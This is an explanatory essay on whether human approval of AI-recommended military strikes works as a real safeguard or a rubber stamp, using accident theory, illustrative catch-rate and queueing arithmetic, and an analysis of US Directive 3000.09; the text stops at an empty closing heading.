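# Human review of AI-assisted weapons decisions: safeguard or rubber stamp?

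## What is a buffer, and why might human approval be one?

Human review of AI-assisted weapons decisions means that a person must accept or reject a machine's recommendation before an armed force acts on it. Military software now sifts intelligence, picks out possible targets and ranks them, and the Pentagon is moving such software into wide operational use, most recently in Iran, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways observe in the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*. A Pentagon official, asked about a growing role for AI in targeting, said the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026). People disagree about whether that human stops the machine's errors or merely approves them. Much of the disagreement is about whether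 human approval works as a buffer, a term from the study of industrial accidents for spare time, capacity or separation that keeps a failure in one part of a system from reaching the next.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical targeting decision that shows where human approval comes in. Intelligence analysts ask the software for targets in their area. It combines intercepted messages between enemy commanders, satellite images of vehicles concealed at one site, and social media posts in which people nearby mention unusual military movement. It then produces a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the likely harm to civilians. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, and the software matches the available aircraft or launchers with munitions. Then new intelligence suggests that the target is about to move. The analyst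 asks for options that use only what is already in position, and the software proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and updates its estimate of harm. A military lawyer and the commander weigh the chance of losing the target against the added danger to civilians, and the commander decides whether to approve the strike.

Suppose the concealed vehicles are farm lorries. The mistake enters at the start of the chain and carries through the ranking, the strike options and the estimate of harm. The analyst might notice it. After that, only the lawyer and the commander can, but they are asked to consider a blast radius and a deadline, not whether the vehicles are lorries. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note more generally that these systems structure a decision before the human comes to it.

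### Perrow's two dimensions

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he sorted technologies along two dimensions. One is interactive complexity, the degree to which parts of a system can affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators cannot see or quickly understand. It is high in a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another, and low on an assembly line, where a breakdown in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with a breakdown at the end.

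The other dimension is coupling. Two things are tightly coupled when there is "no slack or buffer or give" between them, a phrase *When Accidents Are Normal* quotes from Perrow's book. One event then triggers the next so quickly or so rigidly that an error spreads before anyone can intervene. *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopaedia article on his theory, gives the university as an example of loose coupling. It has plenty of unexpected interactions, but a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher (substitution), and a dean can delay or reverse a bad decision. Slack, in his usage, means spare supplies, equipment and people. Loosely coupled systems tend to have slack, buffers and substitutes available by luck, while tightly coupled ones have only those that someone designed in. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once rules on separation and narrow lanes put distance between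 aircraft.

Three Mile Island had both properties. Four failures coincided, and Perrow argues that operators would have coped easily with any one of them alone. Moisture from a leaky seal shut down two cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then opened as it should but stuck open. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the stuck one. Perrow credits a newcomer, who arrived about two hours after the accident began, with the insight that saved the rest of the core.

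Perrow concluded that complex and tightly coupled systems, among which he counted weapon systems, will have such accidents sooner or later however hard people try. *Beyond Normal Accidents* presents this theory as needlessly pessimistic about what engineers can do, and *Machine Failing* (2024) offers a military counter-example, a preventable accident in a complex and tightly coupled system. Near the end of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery failed to intercept a Scud missile because of a timing error in its software, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they doubted that operators would run the computer for so long without a restart.

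Perrow separates the rare "system accident", in which small failures combine unforeseeably, from the far more common kind, in which one component fails and somebody could have prevented it. Mistaking lorries for a military column is an accident of the common kind. The case for a buffer in targeting therefore depends on coupling, not on accidents being inevitable. Perrow's example of coupling is the dam, a simple system in which one failure brings on others because nothing isolates it. In a targeting chain, too, an ordinary, avoidable mistake can cause harm if nothing interrupts it.

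Perrow warned that extra safeguards add complexity and can create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. He also cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied near misses in the US nuclear forces and argued that redundancy may do more harm than good. An approval step could cause similar problems. An analyst who knows that a lawyer and a commander will review the target later has a reason to check it less carefully, and the lawyer and commander may assume that the analyst has already checked it.

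Perrow (1999), in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, still recommended redesigning complex systems by breaking them into units with monitored links between them, and accepted that this would reduce efficiency. An approval step is at least intended to be a monitored link.

### The person as circuit breaker

Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, carried the theory over to weapons. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, starts from the time that passes between the moment a machine begins to fail and the moment a person can correct it. The longer that time, the more harm the machine can do, and the harm also grows with its speed, its ammunition and its reach. Three arrangements give a person different amounts of control over that interval:

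| Arrangement | What the machine does | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Performs a task, then stops and waits | Approve or refuse before anything further happens |
| Human on the loop | Keeps going unless someone halts it | Intervene, after some delay |
| Human out of the loop | Runs to the end of its task | Find out afterwards |

Scharre's example of an out-of-the-loop system is a household thermostat while its owner is away. He is wary of the arrangement in the middle row, because an inattentive driver in a self-driving car at motorway speed has a steering wheel and a brake but only "the illusion of control".

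Scharre's model for good practice is the C-RAM, an American system that protects bases against rockets, artillery and mortars. Its radars find and track incoming rounds, and its software marks off a no-fire zone around friendly aircraft. A human operator verifies that the object is a rocket or a mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, then presses a button, and the weapon completes the engagement automatically. Software could in theory do the whole job, and it tracks aircraft more reliably than a person, but Scharre wants the operator there for situations that the designers did not foresee. In Perrow's terms, he writes, the human creates a buffer and loosens the coupling, much as a circuit breaker on a stock exchange halts trading when prices fall too fast.

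Scharre claims only that the circuit breaker separates one engagement from the next, so that a single fault does not lead to a long run of wrongful shots. He concedes that a person in the loop will not necessarily prevent the failure and may learn of it only afterward. The commander in the targeting case has the harder job of stopping the first strike. Even preventing repeated errors requires someone to see what the last strike hit before approving another, which a commander who approves twenty targets at one sitting cannot do.

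Human approval is also not always practical, because people cannot press buttons fast enough when rockets arrive in large numbers. Scharre counted at least 30 countries whose defensive systems had a mode that puts the human on the loop, supervising the system rather than approving each shot. He regards those systems as riskier than the C-RAM but defensible, because they guard crewed ships, vehicles and bases, fire at objects rather than at people, and have operators close enough to switch them off by hand.

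### Advice and weapons

The C-RAM is a weapon because it fires, whereas the software in the targeting case is a decision-support system, which informs or recommends a decision but does not itself release a weapon. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets on its own once someone has activated it. The sophistication of a system does not determine whether it is an autonomous weapon. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy radar emitters by itself in the early 1990s. Procedure keeps Anduril's far newer Altius drone in the semi-autonomous class. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) recounts from an interview with the company's chief executive that the Altius can reportedly carry out an entire mission alone, but its operator must make the final call on each target.

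With decision support, the weapon itself may have no autonomy. A pilot can drop an unguided bomb on a building that software selected. Rules about autonomous weapons may therefore not cover the stage where the error arose. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the main US directive on autonomy in weapons does not extend to decision-support systems.

Official documents can also use the loop terms loosely. A revision of US targeting doctrine, approved without public notice in April 2026 and reviewed by Bloomberg, describes current practice as "human in the loop" and defines this as a human initiating actions. It envisages future systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor, which amounts to a human on the loop. Scharre's definition instead depends on who must approve the action at the end. Read literally, the doctrine's wording would put a human in the loop as soon as an analyst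 asked the software for a list, regardless of what happened at the approval step.

### Three conditions

For an approval step to work as a buffer, the reviewer needs time to hold the decision, evidence that does not come from the machine, and the authority and will to refuse. Scharre retells an episode from the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo in which these conditions were all met, though barely. The air operations centre sent an F-15E crew to attack a mobile radar in Serbia, and the crew launched a guided weapon at the coordinates it had supplied. The weapons officer steered the weapon using an infrared sensor in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact the picture cleared, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer ditched the weapon in an empty field. The tape later showed a Serbian Orthodox church and no identifiable radar. No AI had recommended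 the target, but the officer was in the same position as a reviewer, with a few seconds to act, a view of the site that did not depend on whoever supplied the coordinates, and no need to ask permission.

Time here means that the strike waits for the reviewer. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) describes human and machine as running separate cycles of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, possibly at very different speeds, and identifies the point where the cycles meet as a critical source of failure. Time pressure can also come from the situation, as in the opening case, where the target was about to leave. If a commander cannot delay the decision, their review does not loosen the coupling, even when the software runs slowly.

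A reviewer needs independent evidence because safeguards that look independent can fail from the same cause. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had power from the grid and from backup diesel generators. In 2011 an earthquake cut off the grid, and the tsunami it set off flooded 12 of the 13 generators. A commander who checks a recommendation against the confidence level and source list on the same screen has a similarly weak backup. If the software has misread a satellite image, the recommendation and the commander's check will both be wrong. This is a shared-cause error, in which the machine and the reviewer both go wrong because they rely on the same faulty source.

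The authority to stop a strike and the will to do so can rest with different people. Perrow saw a standing dilemma in risky systems, because tight coupling favours quick decisions from the top, while complexity favours leaving decisions to people lower down who can make sense of small, odd failures. In targeting, the analyst who might recognise a lorry may have no power to stop the strike, and the commander who has that power may see only a summary. Even someone with clear authority may lack the will to use it. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, which experimenters have measured in many settings. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting machine advice that is correct or more reliable than one's own judgment.

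The opposite fault matters because refusal is not good in itself. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, mentions that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, since the flight computer sets the angle better than they can and correcting it by hand makes a crash more likely. She thinks that merely placing a human in front of a machine gives "a false sense of security". Her argument is a stronger objection to careless faith in the approval step than to the step itself. The pilot trusts the computer with a narrow task that the Navy understands well, but whether a building is a lawful target is a much less settled question.

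An approval step can satisfy a rule on paper and still lack everything that would make it a buffer. The commander in the opening case might have one minute to decide, know nothing about the site except what the software has displayed, and remember that the last officer to refuse a high-confidence target had to explain to a superior why it got away. If the commander approves, the log will contain a name, a rank, a time and a note that a lawyer attended, which would satisfy any rule that only requires a person to approve each strike. Scharre calls this being in the loop "in name only"; it is more commonly called a rubber stamp. An officer who had an hour, a separate drone feed and no pressure to approve would leave the same log entry. An investigator could distinguish the two only by knowing how often each rejects a wrong recommendation.

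## How many errors can a reviewer stop?

Whether a reviewer is a working check or a rubber stamp depends on two rates. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations the reviewer rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct recommendations the reviewer rejects. In a hypothetical targeting cell, software produces 1,000 recommendations a day, of which 50 (5%) are wrong and 950 are correct. All figures for this cell are invented.

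Suppose the cell has careful reviewers, with a catch rate of 60% and a false rejection rate of 5%. They stop 30 of the 50 wrong targets and approve the other 20. Hurried reviewers, with a catch rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 1%, stop 5 and approve 45.

| | Wrong targets approved | Correct targets rejected | Wrong share of all approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 0 | 5.0% |
| Hurried review | 45 | about 10 | 4.6% |
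| Careful review | 20 | about 48 | 2.2% |

Hurried review barely changes the odds that an approved target is wrong. Careful review more than halves them, but about six in ten of the careful reviewers' rejections are mistakes, because correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. A commander who checked the rejections would find that most of them had blocked a valid target, and might well tell the reviewers to approve more.

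### Errors that machine and reviewer share

Using a flat catch rate of 60% assumes that every error is equally easy to spot. Suppose that 25 of the 50 errors come from outdated records, such as a database entry that still lists a building as a barracks years after the soldiers left. The careful reviewers check the same database, find the same entries and approve all 25 targets. They catch 15 of the other 25 errors, or 60%. So 35 wrong targets pass, and the overall catch rate falls from 60% to 30% even though the reviewers are just as careful.

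These are shared-cause errors, a problem that the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, calls common cause failure. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, put it into a formula while studying software that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays for a human reader. For any two checks on the same case:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses) + covariance

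The covariance term measures whether the cases that are hard for one check are also hard for the other. If it is zero, the two checks fail independently, and the chance that both miss an error is the product of their miss rates. If it is positive, both miss an error more often than that. If it is negative, each tends to catch what the other misses, which is the best reason for having two checks.

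Suppose a second careful reviewer joins the cell, works from the same database, and either reviewer can veto a target. Each misses 70% of errors on average. Both miss all 25 errors from the outdated record, as would a hundred such reviewers. They also both miss 16% of the other 25, which is 4 more, so the pair passes 29 of the 50 errors, or 58%. Multiplying their average miss rates predicts only 49%, or about 25 errors. The nine-point difference is the covariance between their misses.

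Panels that vote have a similar limit. *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical treatment of group decisions, shows that when votes have a correlation of 0.1, a committee of a thousand is equivalent to about ten independent voters. A second piece of software does not guarantee independence either. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report that failures are not independent even between separately developed versions of a program.

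The mammography work also suggests fixing software errors first where the reader depends most on the software. Strigini and colleagues divided cancers into easy and difficult cases, using invented numbers of a realistic size. On easy cases, the reader misses 18% of cancers when the software fails and 14% when it works, so the software makes little difference. On difficult cases, the figures are 90% and 40%. Easy cases are nine-tenths of the total, but making the software ten times less likely to fail on them cuts the overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on the difficult cases cuts it to 17.1%. In the targeting cell, correcting the old database could likewise do more good than improving the software's general accuracy, if that mostly removed errors the reviewers would have caught anyway.

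In the same example, the miss rate rose from 18.9% to 23.5% in a trial where difficult cases made up a fifth of the cancers rather than a tenth, with the same reader and software. So a catch rate from a military exercise applies to a war only if the mix of cases is similar.

### Minutes per case

Five reviewers on duty round the clock have 7,200 working minutes a day. That allows 7.2 minutes per case for 1,000 cases and 43 seconds for 10,000, a round number used for illustration rather than an estimate of any army's caseload. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes are costly, gives the general rule that the number of cases multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' total time. Its evidence for what happens when time runs short comes from patent offices. Promotions that cut examiners' hours per application led them to search less and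 grant more patents, which were less valid on average. Patent review is very different from weapons review, but time pressure made the examiners more lenient, not just more erratic.

How fast the catch rate falls as review time shrinks depends on the task. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) presents a theoretical model of AI-assisted work in which each extra minute of review removes a fixed fraction of the errors still catchable, and some errors stay uncaught however long the reviewer looks. Suppose the cell's reviewers would catch 70% of errors with unlimited time, and catch 60% in the time available at 1,000 cases a day. Doubling that time would then raise the catch rate only to about 69%, and cutting it to a tenth would lower the rate to about 12%, close to that of the hurried reviewers. The shape of the curve is assumed rather than measured, but the model separates errors that reviewers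 could catch with more time from errors that need a different source.

In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a piece for the American advocacy group ARI, the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik proposes a legal minimum of five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement. Commanders could get waivers, and defences against incoming munitions would be exempt. She relies largely on studies of drivers who take back control from a self-driving car. With less than about three seconds, these drivers cannot form even a minimal picture of the road, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven. Viteznik presents five seconds as a floor that makes judgment possible and does not claim that it would be enough. The rule would not limit volume, since five reviewers who spent exactly five seconds on each case could pass 86,400 a day.

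### Why the queue grows before the team is full

The 7.2 minutes are also a ceiling that no team can work at, because cases come in bunches. In the simplest model of a queue, one reviewer takes cases in order, the cases arrive at random, and the time each review takes also varies at random around an average. The load is the share of the day that the reviewer is busy. Then:

average wait = load ÷ (1 − load) × average review time

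At 80% load the average wait is 4 times the review time, and at 95% it is 19 times. At 100% the queue keeps growing. A reviewer needs idle time to clear a sudden bunch of cases, and one who is busy 95% of the time has very little of it.

If each of the five reviewers takes a fifth of the 1,000 cases, each receives one every 7.2 minutes on average. When a review takes 5.8 minutes, the reviewer is busy 80% of the time (an 80% load), and a case waits about 23 minutes for review. Spending one more minute on each case raises the load to 95% and the wait to about two hours and ten minutes. If the five draw from one shared queue instead, those waits fall to roughly 3 and 24 minutes, but the wait still climbs without limit as the load approaches 100%. At 80% load, the idle fifth of each shift is slack in Perrow's sense, and it keeps the wait short enough for a review to be useful, though a staffing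 officer might regard it as waste.

Bartolucci and Vivo use a more general formula in which uneven review times make the wait longer. If every review took the same time, the average wait would halve. A few very long reviews lengthen it by holding up every case behind them. A reviewer who investigates one odd case therefore delays the others, which gives the reviewer a reason not to investigate.

### What an overloaded team can do

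Suppose the software's output rises to 10,000 recommendations a day, 500 of them wrong, and the cell still has five people on duty. The cell can hold cases until someone has time to review them. Review still acts as a buffer because nobody strikes an unreviewed target, but at the old pace the backlog grows by about 9,000 cases a day, and many of the targets will have moved before anyone reviews them. The cell could instead add reviewers, but it would need 50 on duty at any moment to restore the old review time, and if they all consult the old database, they will all miss the same errors.

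Dropping cases also preserves the buffer. If the cell picks 1,000 recommendations at random each day and discards the rest, it gives up 8,550 correct targets but approves no more wrong ones than before. Picking by confidence score is riskier, because the software may give a high score to a building that its database wrongly lists as a barracks.

The remaining choice is to review faster. The catch rate then falls to 12%, and the cell approves about 440 wrong targets a day, compared with 20 when the careful reviewers had only 1,000 cases. Only this option keeps up the tempo without more staff, but it gives up most of the protection that review provides.

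Reviewers can also start approving cases unchecked without being ordered to. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a rational reviewer checks a case only if its apparent risk of error exceeds a threshold, which rises as delaying other cases becomes more harmful. In one of their calculations, risky cases become more common, the queue lengthens, and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. Even with no psychological bias, the reviewer then approves without checking some cases that have nearly a one-in-three chance of being wrong. They built the model for offices, where a missed error comes back later as extra work for the same team. A wrongful strike may never come back to the reviewer, so careless checking would not necessarily cause the same congestion in a targeting cell.

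The number of errors a reviewer can stop depends heavily on what happens to cases that nobody reviews in time. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, requires the system to treat an action as refused if no operator can review it while it is still reversible. The opposite default, approving the action when nobody is available, removes the check when the workload is heavy. Nobody can reverse a strike, so the review has to finish before the weapon is released or, for some weapons, before it hits.

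### Unable to tell, or too ready to approve

Signal detection theory, a standard account of how people and instruments pick signals out of noise, separates two possible causes of a low catch rate: low sensitivity and a high criterion. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who supervise AI. In this model, each recommendation arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong recommendations arouse more suspicion on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines a d′ of zero as the inability to distinguish signal from noise. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer rejects a recommendation.

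If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, then

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. The careful reviewers have a d′ of about 1.9 and the hurried ones about 1.0, so the hurried reviewers are worse at telling right from wrong and also quicker to approve.

Suppose two reviewers each catch 10% of errors. The first has a d′ of zero and in effect rejects a tenth of all cases at random, so he rejects 5 wrong targets and 95 correct ones a day. The second is as sensitive as the careful reviewers but rejects only when almost certain, so she rejects 5 wrong targets and fewer than one correct target a day. Telling the first reviewer to be stricter does little good, because if he rejected half of all cases, he would stop 25 wrong targets but also reject 475 correct ones. He needs better evidence, or better training in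 reading it. The second reviewer could stop 30 wrong targets a day with the evidence and training she already has if she lowered her threshold to the careful reviewers' level.

A reviewing officer may not be free to lower her threshold for rejecting a target. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes monitoring, which it treats as signal detection, from intervention, which requires the opportunity, capability and resources to stop or change what the system does. An officer who recognises bad targets but has no practical way to refuse them will still stop few of them.

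Relying on the machine can also be rational. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, modelled a weapon operator who knows how accurate the machine is and has information uncorrelated with the machine's. They defined the human's share of responsibility for the outcome as the proportion of uncertainty about the operator's decision that remained once the machine's classification of the target was known. When the machine's sensitivity was more than twice the operator's, that share fell below 20%, even though the operator could overrule the machine on every target. The operator relied less on a superior machine if the two weighed the consequences of errors very differently, as they might if an officer gave more weight to civilian deaths than the designers had.

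Douer and Meyer conclude from this that simply demanding a human in the loop can be misleading. The conclusion seems right, but their measure tracks independence from the machine rather than usefulness, so an operator who decided by tossing a coin would score 100%. They also assume that the human's information is uncorrelated with the machine's, which favors the human because it rules out cases like the outdated record.

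### Reading an override rate

Armies can count how often reviewers reject a recommendation far more easily than they can establish how many errors those reviewers caught. The override rate mixes the two kinds of rejection:

override rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false rejection rate

The careful reviewers override 7.75% of cases and the hurried ones 1.45%. The hurried reviewers are close to a rubber stamp, but their low override rate alone doesn't show this, because a flawless reviewer would have the same rate if the software erred in 1.45% of cases. Earlier screening can also lower the rate. If analysts remove 45 of the 50 wrong targets before the list reaches the commander, a commander who catches three of the remaining five and rejects nothing else is doing the job well but overrides only about 0.3% of the cases.

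A high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careful either. The reviewer with a d′ of zero overrides 10% of recommendations, more than the careful reviewers do, but stops only a sixth as many errors. Algorithm aversion would also raise the rate. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a related criticism of research on AI assistance. Studies often report accuracy and agreement with the machine, but neither measure shows where people set their threshold for evidence. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) cautiously write of operators' "apparent" over-reliance. The same caution applies to a log full of approvals, even though experiments have shown that people do accept wrong advice.

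If we know the error rate, we can use the override rate to calculate the largest share of errors that reviewers could have caught. Reviewers cannot catch more errors than the number of recommendations they reject, so that share is at most the override rate divided by the error rate. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, an override rate of 1.45% means reviewers caught at most 29% of the errors. An override rate of 0.1% would mean they caught at most 2%, and it would then be fair to call the review a rubber stamp.

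The error rate has to come from evidence that neither the software nor the reviewers used. Suppose auditors check the cell's 1,000 recommendations against the same outdated database. They will count the 25 errors it caused as correct targets and find only the other 25. Because the reviewers stopped 15 of those, the auditors will report a catch rate of 60%, when the true rate is 15 out of 50, or 30%.

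## What does the US directive on autonomous weapons require?

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, does not require anyone to measure how many errors a reviewer catches. The Department of Defense issued this internal policy in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It covers the whole life of a weapon, from design and purchase to testing and use in combat.

The central requirement in both versions of the directive is that the department must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase is identical in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) and its *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official news report, attributes the revision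 to changes in technology, the department's structure and the security environment, and describes the core of the policy as unchanged. The 2023 glossary defines "failure", "fielding" and "target selection", but not "appropriate".

### A rule about design

The sentence sets out what a weapon must allow people to do, but it does not require a person to approve each shot. The directive has a procedure for authorising weapons that choose their own targets. Contrary to many news reports, US policy does not prohibit such weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). "Human judgment" there means that people are involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not that they control it manually. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon to search a stretch of desert for enemy radars could therefore meet the standard without seeing any of the targets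 it hits.

Just Security reads the directive as not currently authorising any fully autonomous offensive weapon. The two readings are compatible, because the directive neither bans these weapons nor approves them in advance, and most need individual permission. A Pentagon official went further in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, claiming that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That may describe practice fairly, but the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further operator intervention once activated.

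American diplomats have defended the standard's vagueness as deliberate. At UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2016, many participants wanted "meaningful human control", a rival standard whose meaning is also disputed. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016), a coalition that seeks a ban, recorded that the United States preferred its own phrase. According to Just Security's summary of a statement that year, the US mission to the UN said that the right level of human judgment depends on the weapon's operating environment. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the United States rejected "a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" and added that the right level can differ even between functions of a single weapon.

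That paper, the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), also explains what the judgment is for. Its central concern is that machines should help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. On this view, more human involvement is not always better, because a missile that corrects its own course may hit the intended target more reliably than one a person steers.

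But a weapon can do exactly what a commander intends and still hit the wrong target. If a commander approves a strike on farm lorries, believing they are military vehicles, an accurate missile will destroy the lorries. The directive aims to reduce "unintended engagements", which the Department of Defense defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. Under a literal reading of that definition, the strike on the lorries might not count as unintended if it hurt nobody nearby, because the commander meant to hit those vehicles. The directive is better suited to preventing a weapon from straying from its orders than to preventing an order based on bad information.

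### Testing

The Department of Defense must test a weapon's hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get an operator's input before continuing. Testers also look for unexpected behaviour. When engineers change the software, the department must check that the change has not weakened critical safety features. Any AI in the weapon must be quick to reprogram.

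The wording of these duties has become more cautious. The Department of Defense's 2012 text required testing, training and doctrine to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the 2023 text requires them to provide "sufficient confidence" of this. In the newer text, minimising failures means reducing the risk of unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. This is more realistic about what tests can establish, but someone has to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

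Several of the directive's requirements concern the operator. The interface must make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform on its own. It must also report the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment. The 2023 revision added a requirement for data sources that the relevant personnel can inspect and audit.

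These rules could help a reviewer, but none of them guarantees that the reviewer will have independent evidence. An operator may be able to see which database supplied a target and still have nothing to check the target against. The rules also don't require testers to plant wrong targets among correct ones and count how many of the wrong ones the operator rejects.

The services must also watch for changes in a weapon's surroundings that call for new tests. The same kind of monitoring would be useful for human review, but it would need a baseline, and no one has measured how often reviewers catch errors.

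### Senior review and its exemptions

Some weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development begins and again before the armed forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first decision, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

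Before development, the officials check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they look for a demonstration that the interface, doctrine and training really do allow operators to exercise that judgment. The 2023 directive applies this review as follows:

| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | Senior review |
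|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | Required, except for certain defences of bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed drones that fire only at objects |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | Required, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic attack, against objects |

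A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets that an operator has selected. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that destroys itself on impact, could pursue a selected target even after losing contact with the operator. A semi-autonomous weapon may also find and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the selected ones and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select.

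Such a weapon is therefore exempt from senior review because a human selects the target. An operator counts as selecting a target whether she studies it for an hour or accepts the first item on a list. The weapon must still pass its tests and a legal review, and its operators must still be trained, but the three officials do not have to ask for a demonstration that operators select targets well.

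An operator-supervised weapon must, by definition, be designed so that operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Operators must therefore have enough time to prevent such damage, though the definition doesn't specify how long. The directive does not similarly require that the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon have enough time and information to recognise a wrong target before selecting it.

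An operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and leave the weapon to engage its members. The directive rules out selecting a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the original decision still allows the drones to hunt them one by one. If it does, a person has approved an attack on the formation, but the swarm identifies which of the scattered vehicles belonged to it.

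The 2023 revision changed the exemptions. In 2012, the Department of Defense required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not pick new targets if they lost communications. The 2023 exemption instead excludes any weapon with a mode intended for autonomous operation. The revision also added the exemption for defending drones and limited all the defensive exemptions to targeting objects, where the earlier text had excluded only the selection of humans as targets.

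The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version explicitly stated that the legal review could not be waived. The 2023 version drops those words, but it also requires legal reviews in a separate paragraph that the waiver provision does not mention. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, Congress has since required the defense secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason for it, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver is likely to last.

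### Where decision-support software falls

The directive applies to weapon systems. The 2023 version expressly excludes autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, which the 2012 version did not. This change may not have narrowed the policy, since the 2012 version was also about weapons, but it makes it hard to argue that the directive covers a program that only recommends targets.

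The directive covers weapon systems, but its boundary is awkward because the same software can run inside a weapon or separately from one. Suppose a program spots vehicles in images and ranks them by likely military value. If it is built into a drone that shows its operator the ranking and waits for a choice, it is part of a semi-autonomous weapon, and the department has to test it under the directive. If it runs on a server at headquarters and sends the ranking to an analyst, it probably falls outside the directive. The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the department's military dictionary, which leaves room for interpretation about how closely a program must connect to a weapon to count as part of it.

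The directive also excludes unguided munitions, so if an aircraft dropped an unguided bomb on the target the analyst chose, the policy would cover neither the software nor the bomb. It would usually cover a guided missile, but testing the missile would not reveal that the software had misidentified lorries as a military column.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes to close this gap by treating the AI-enabled "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That would extend testing duties to the stage where many errors begin. It could also cover much ordinary software, because a map or a database can contribute to a strike. Just Security proposes a more modest update that says where planning software belongs. Its example is "agentic warfare", a term from the company Scale AI for systems that go beyond sorting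 information to plan, test and carry out actions in several steps.

Software outside the directive is still subject to the Pentagon's AI ethical principles, which were adopted in 2020, are reprinted in the directive and apply to the department's AI capabilities in general. They call for testing, for methods that people can audit and for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" from personnel. The principles repeat the directive's word "appropriate" without explaining what it means for an officer reading a ranked list.

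### Targeting doctrine and the law of war

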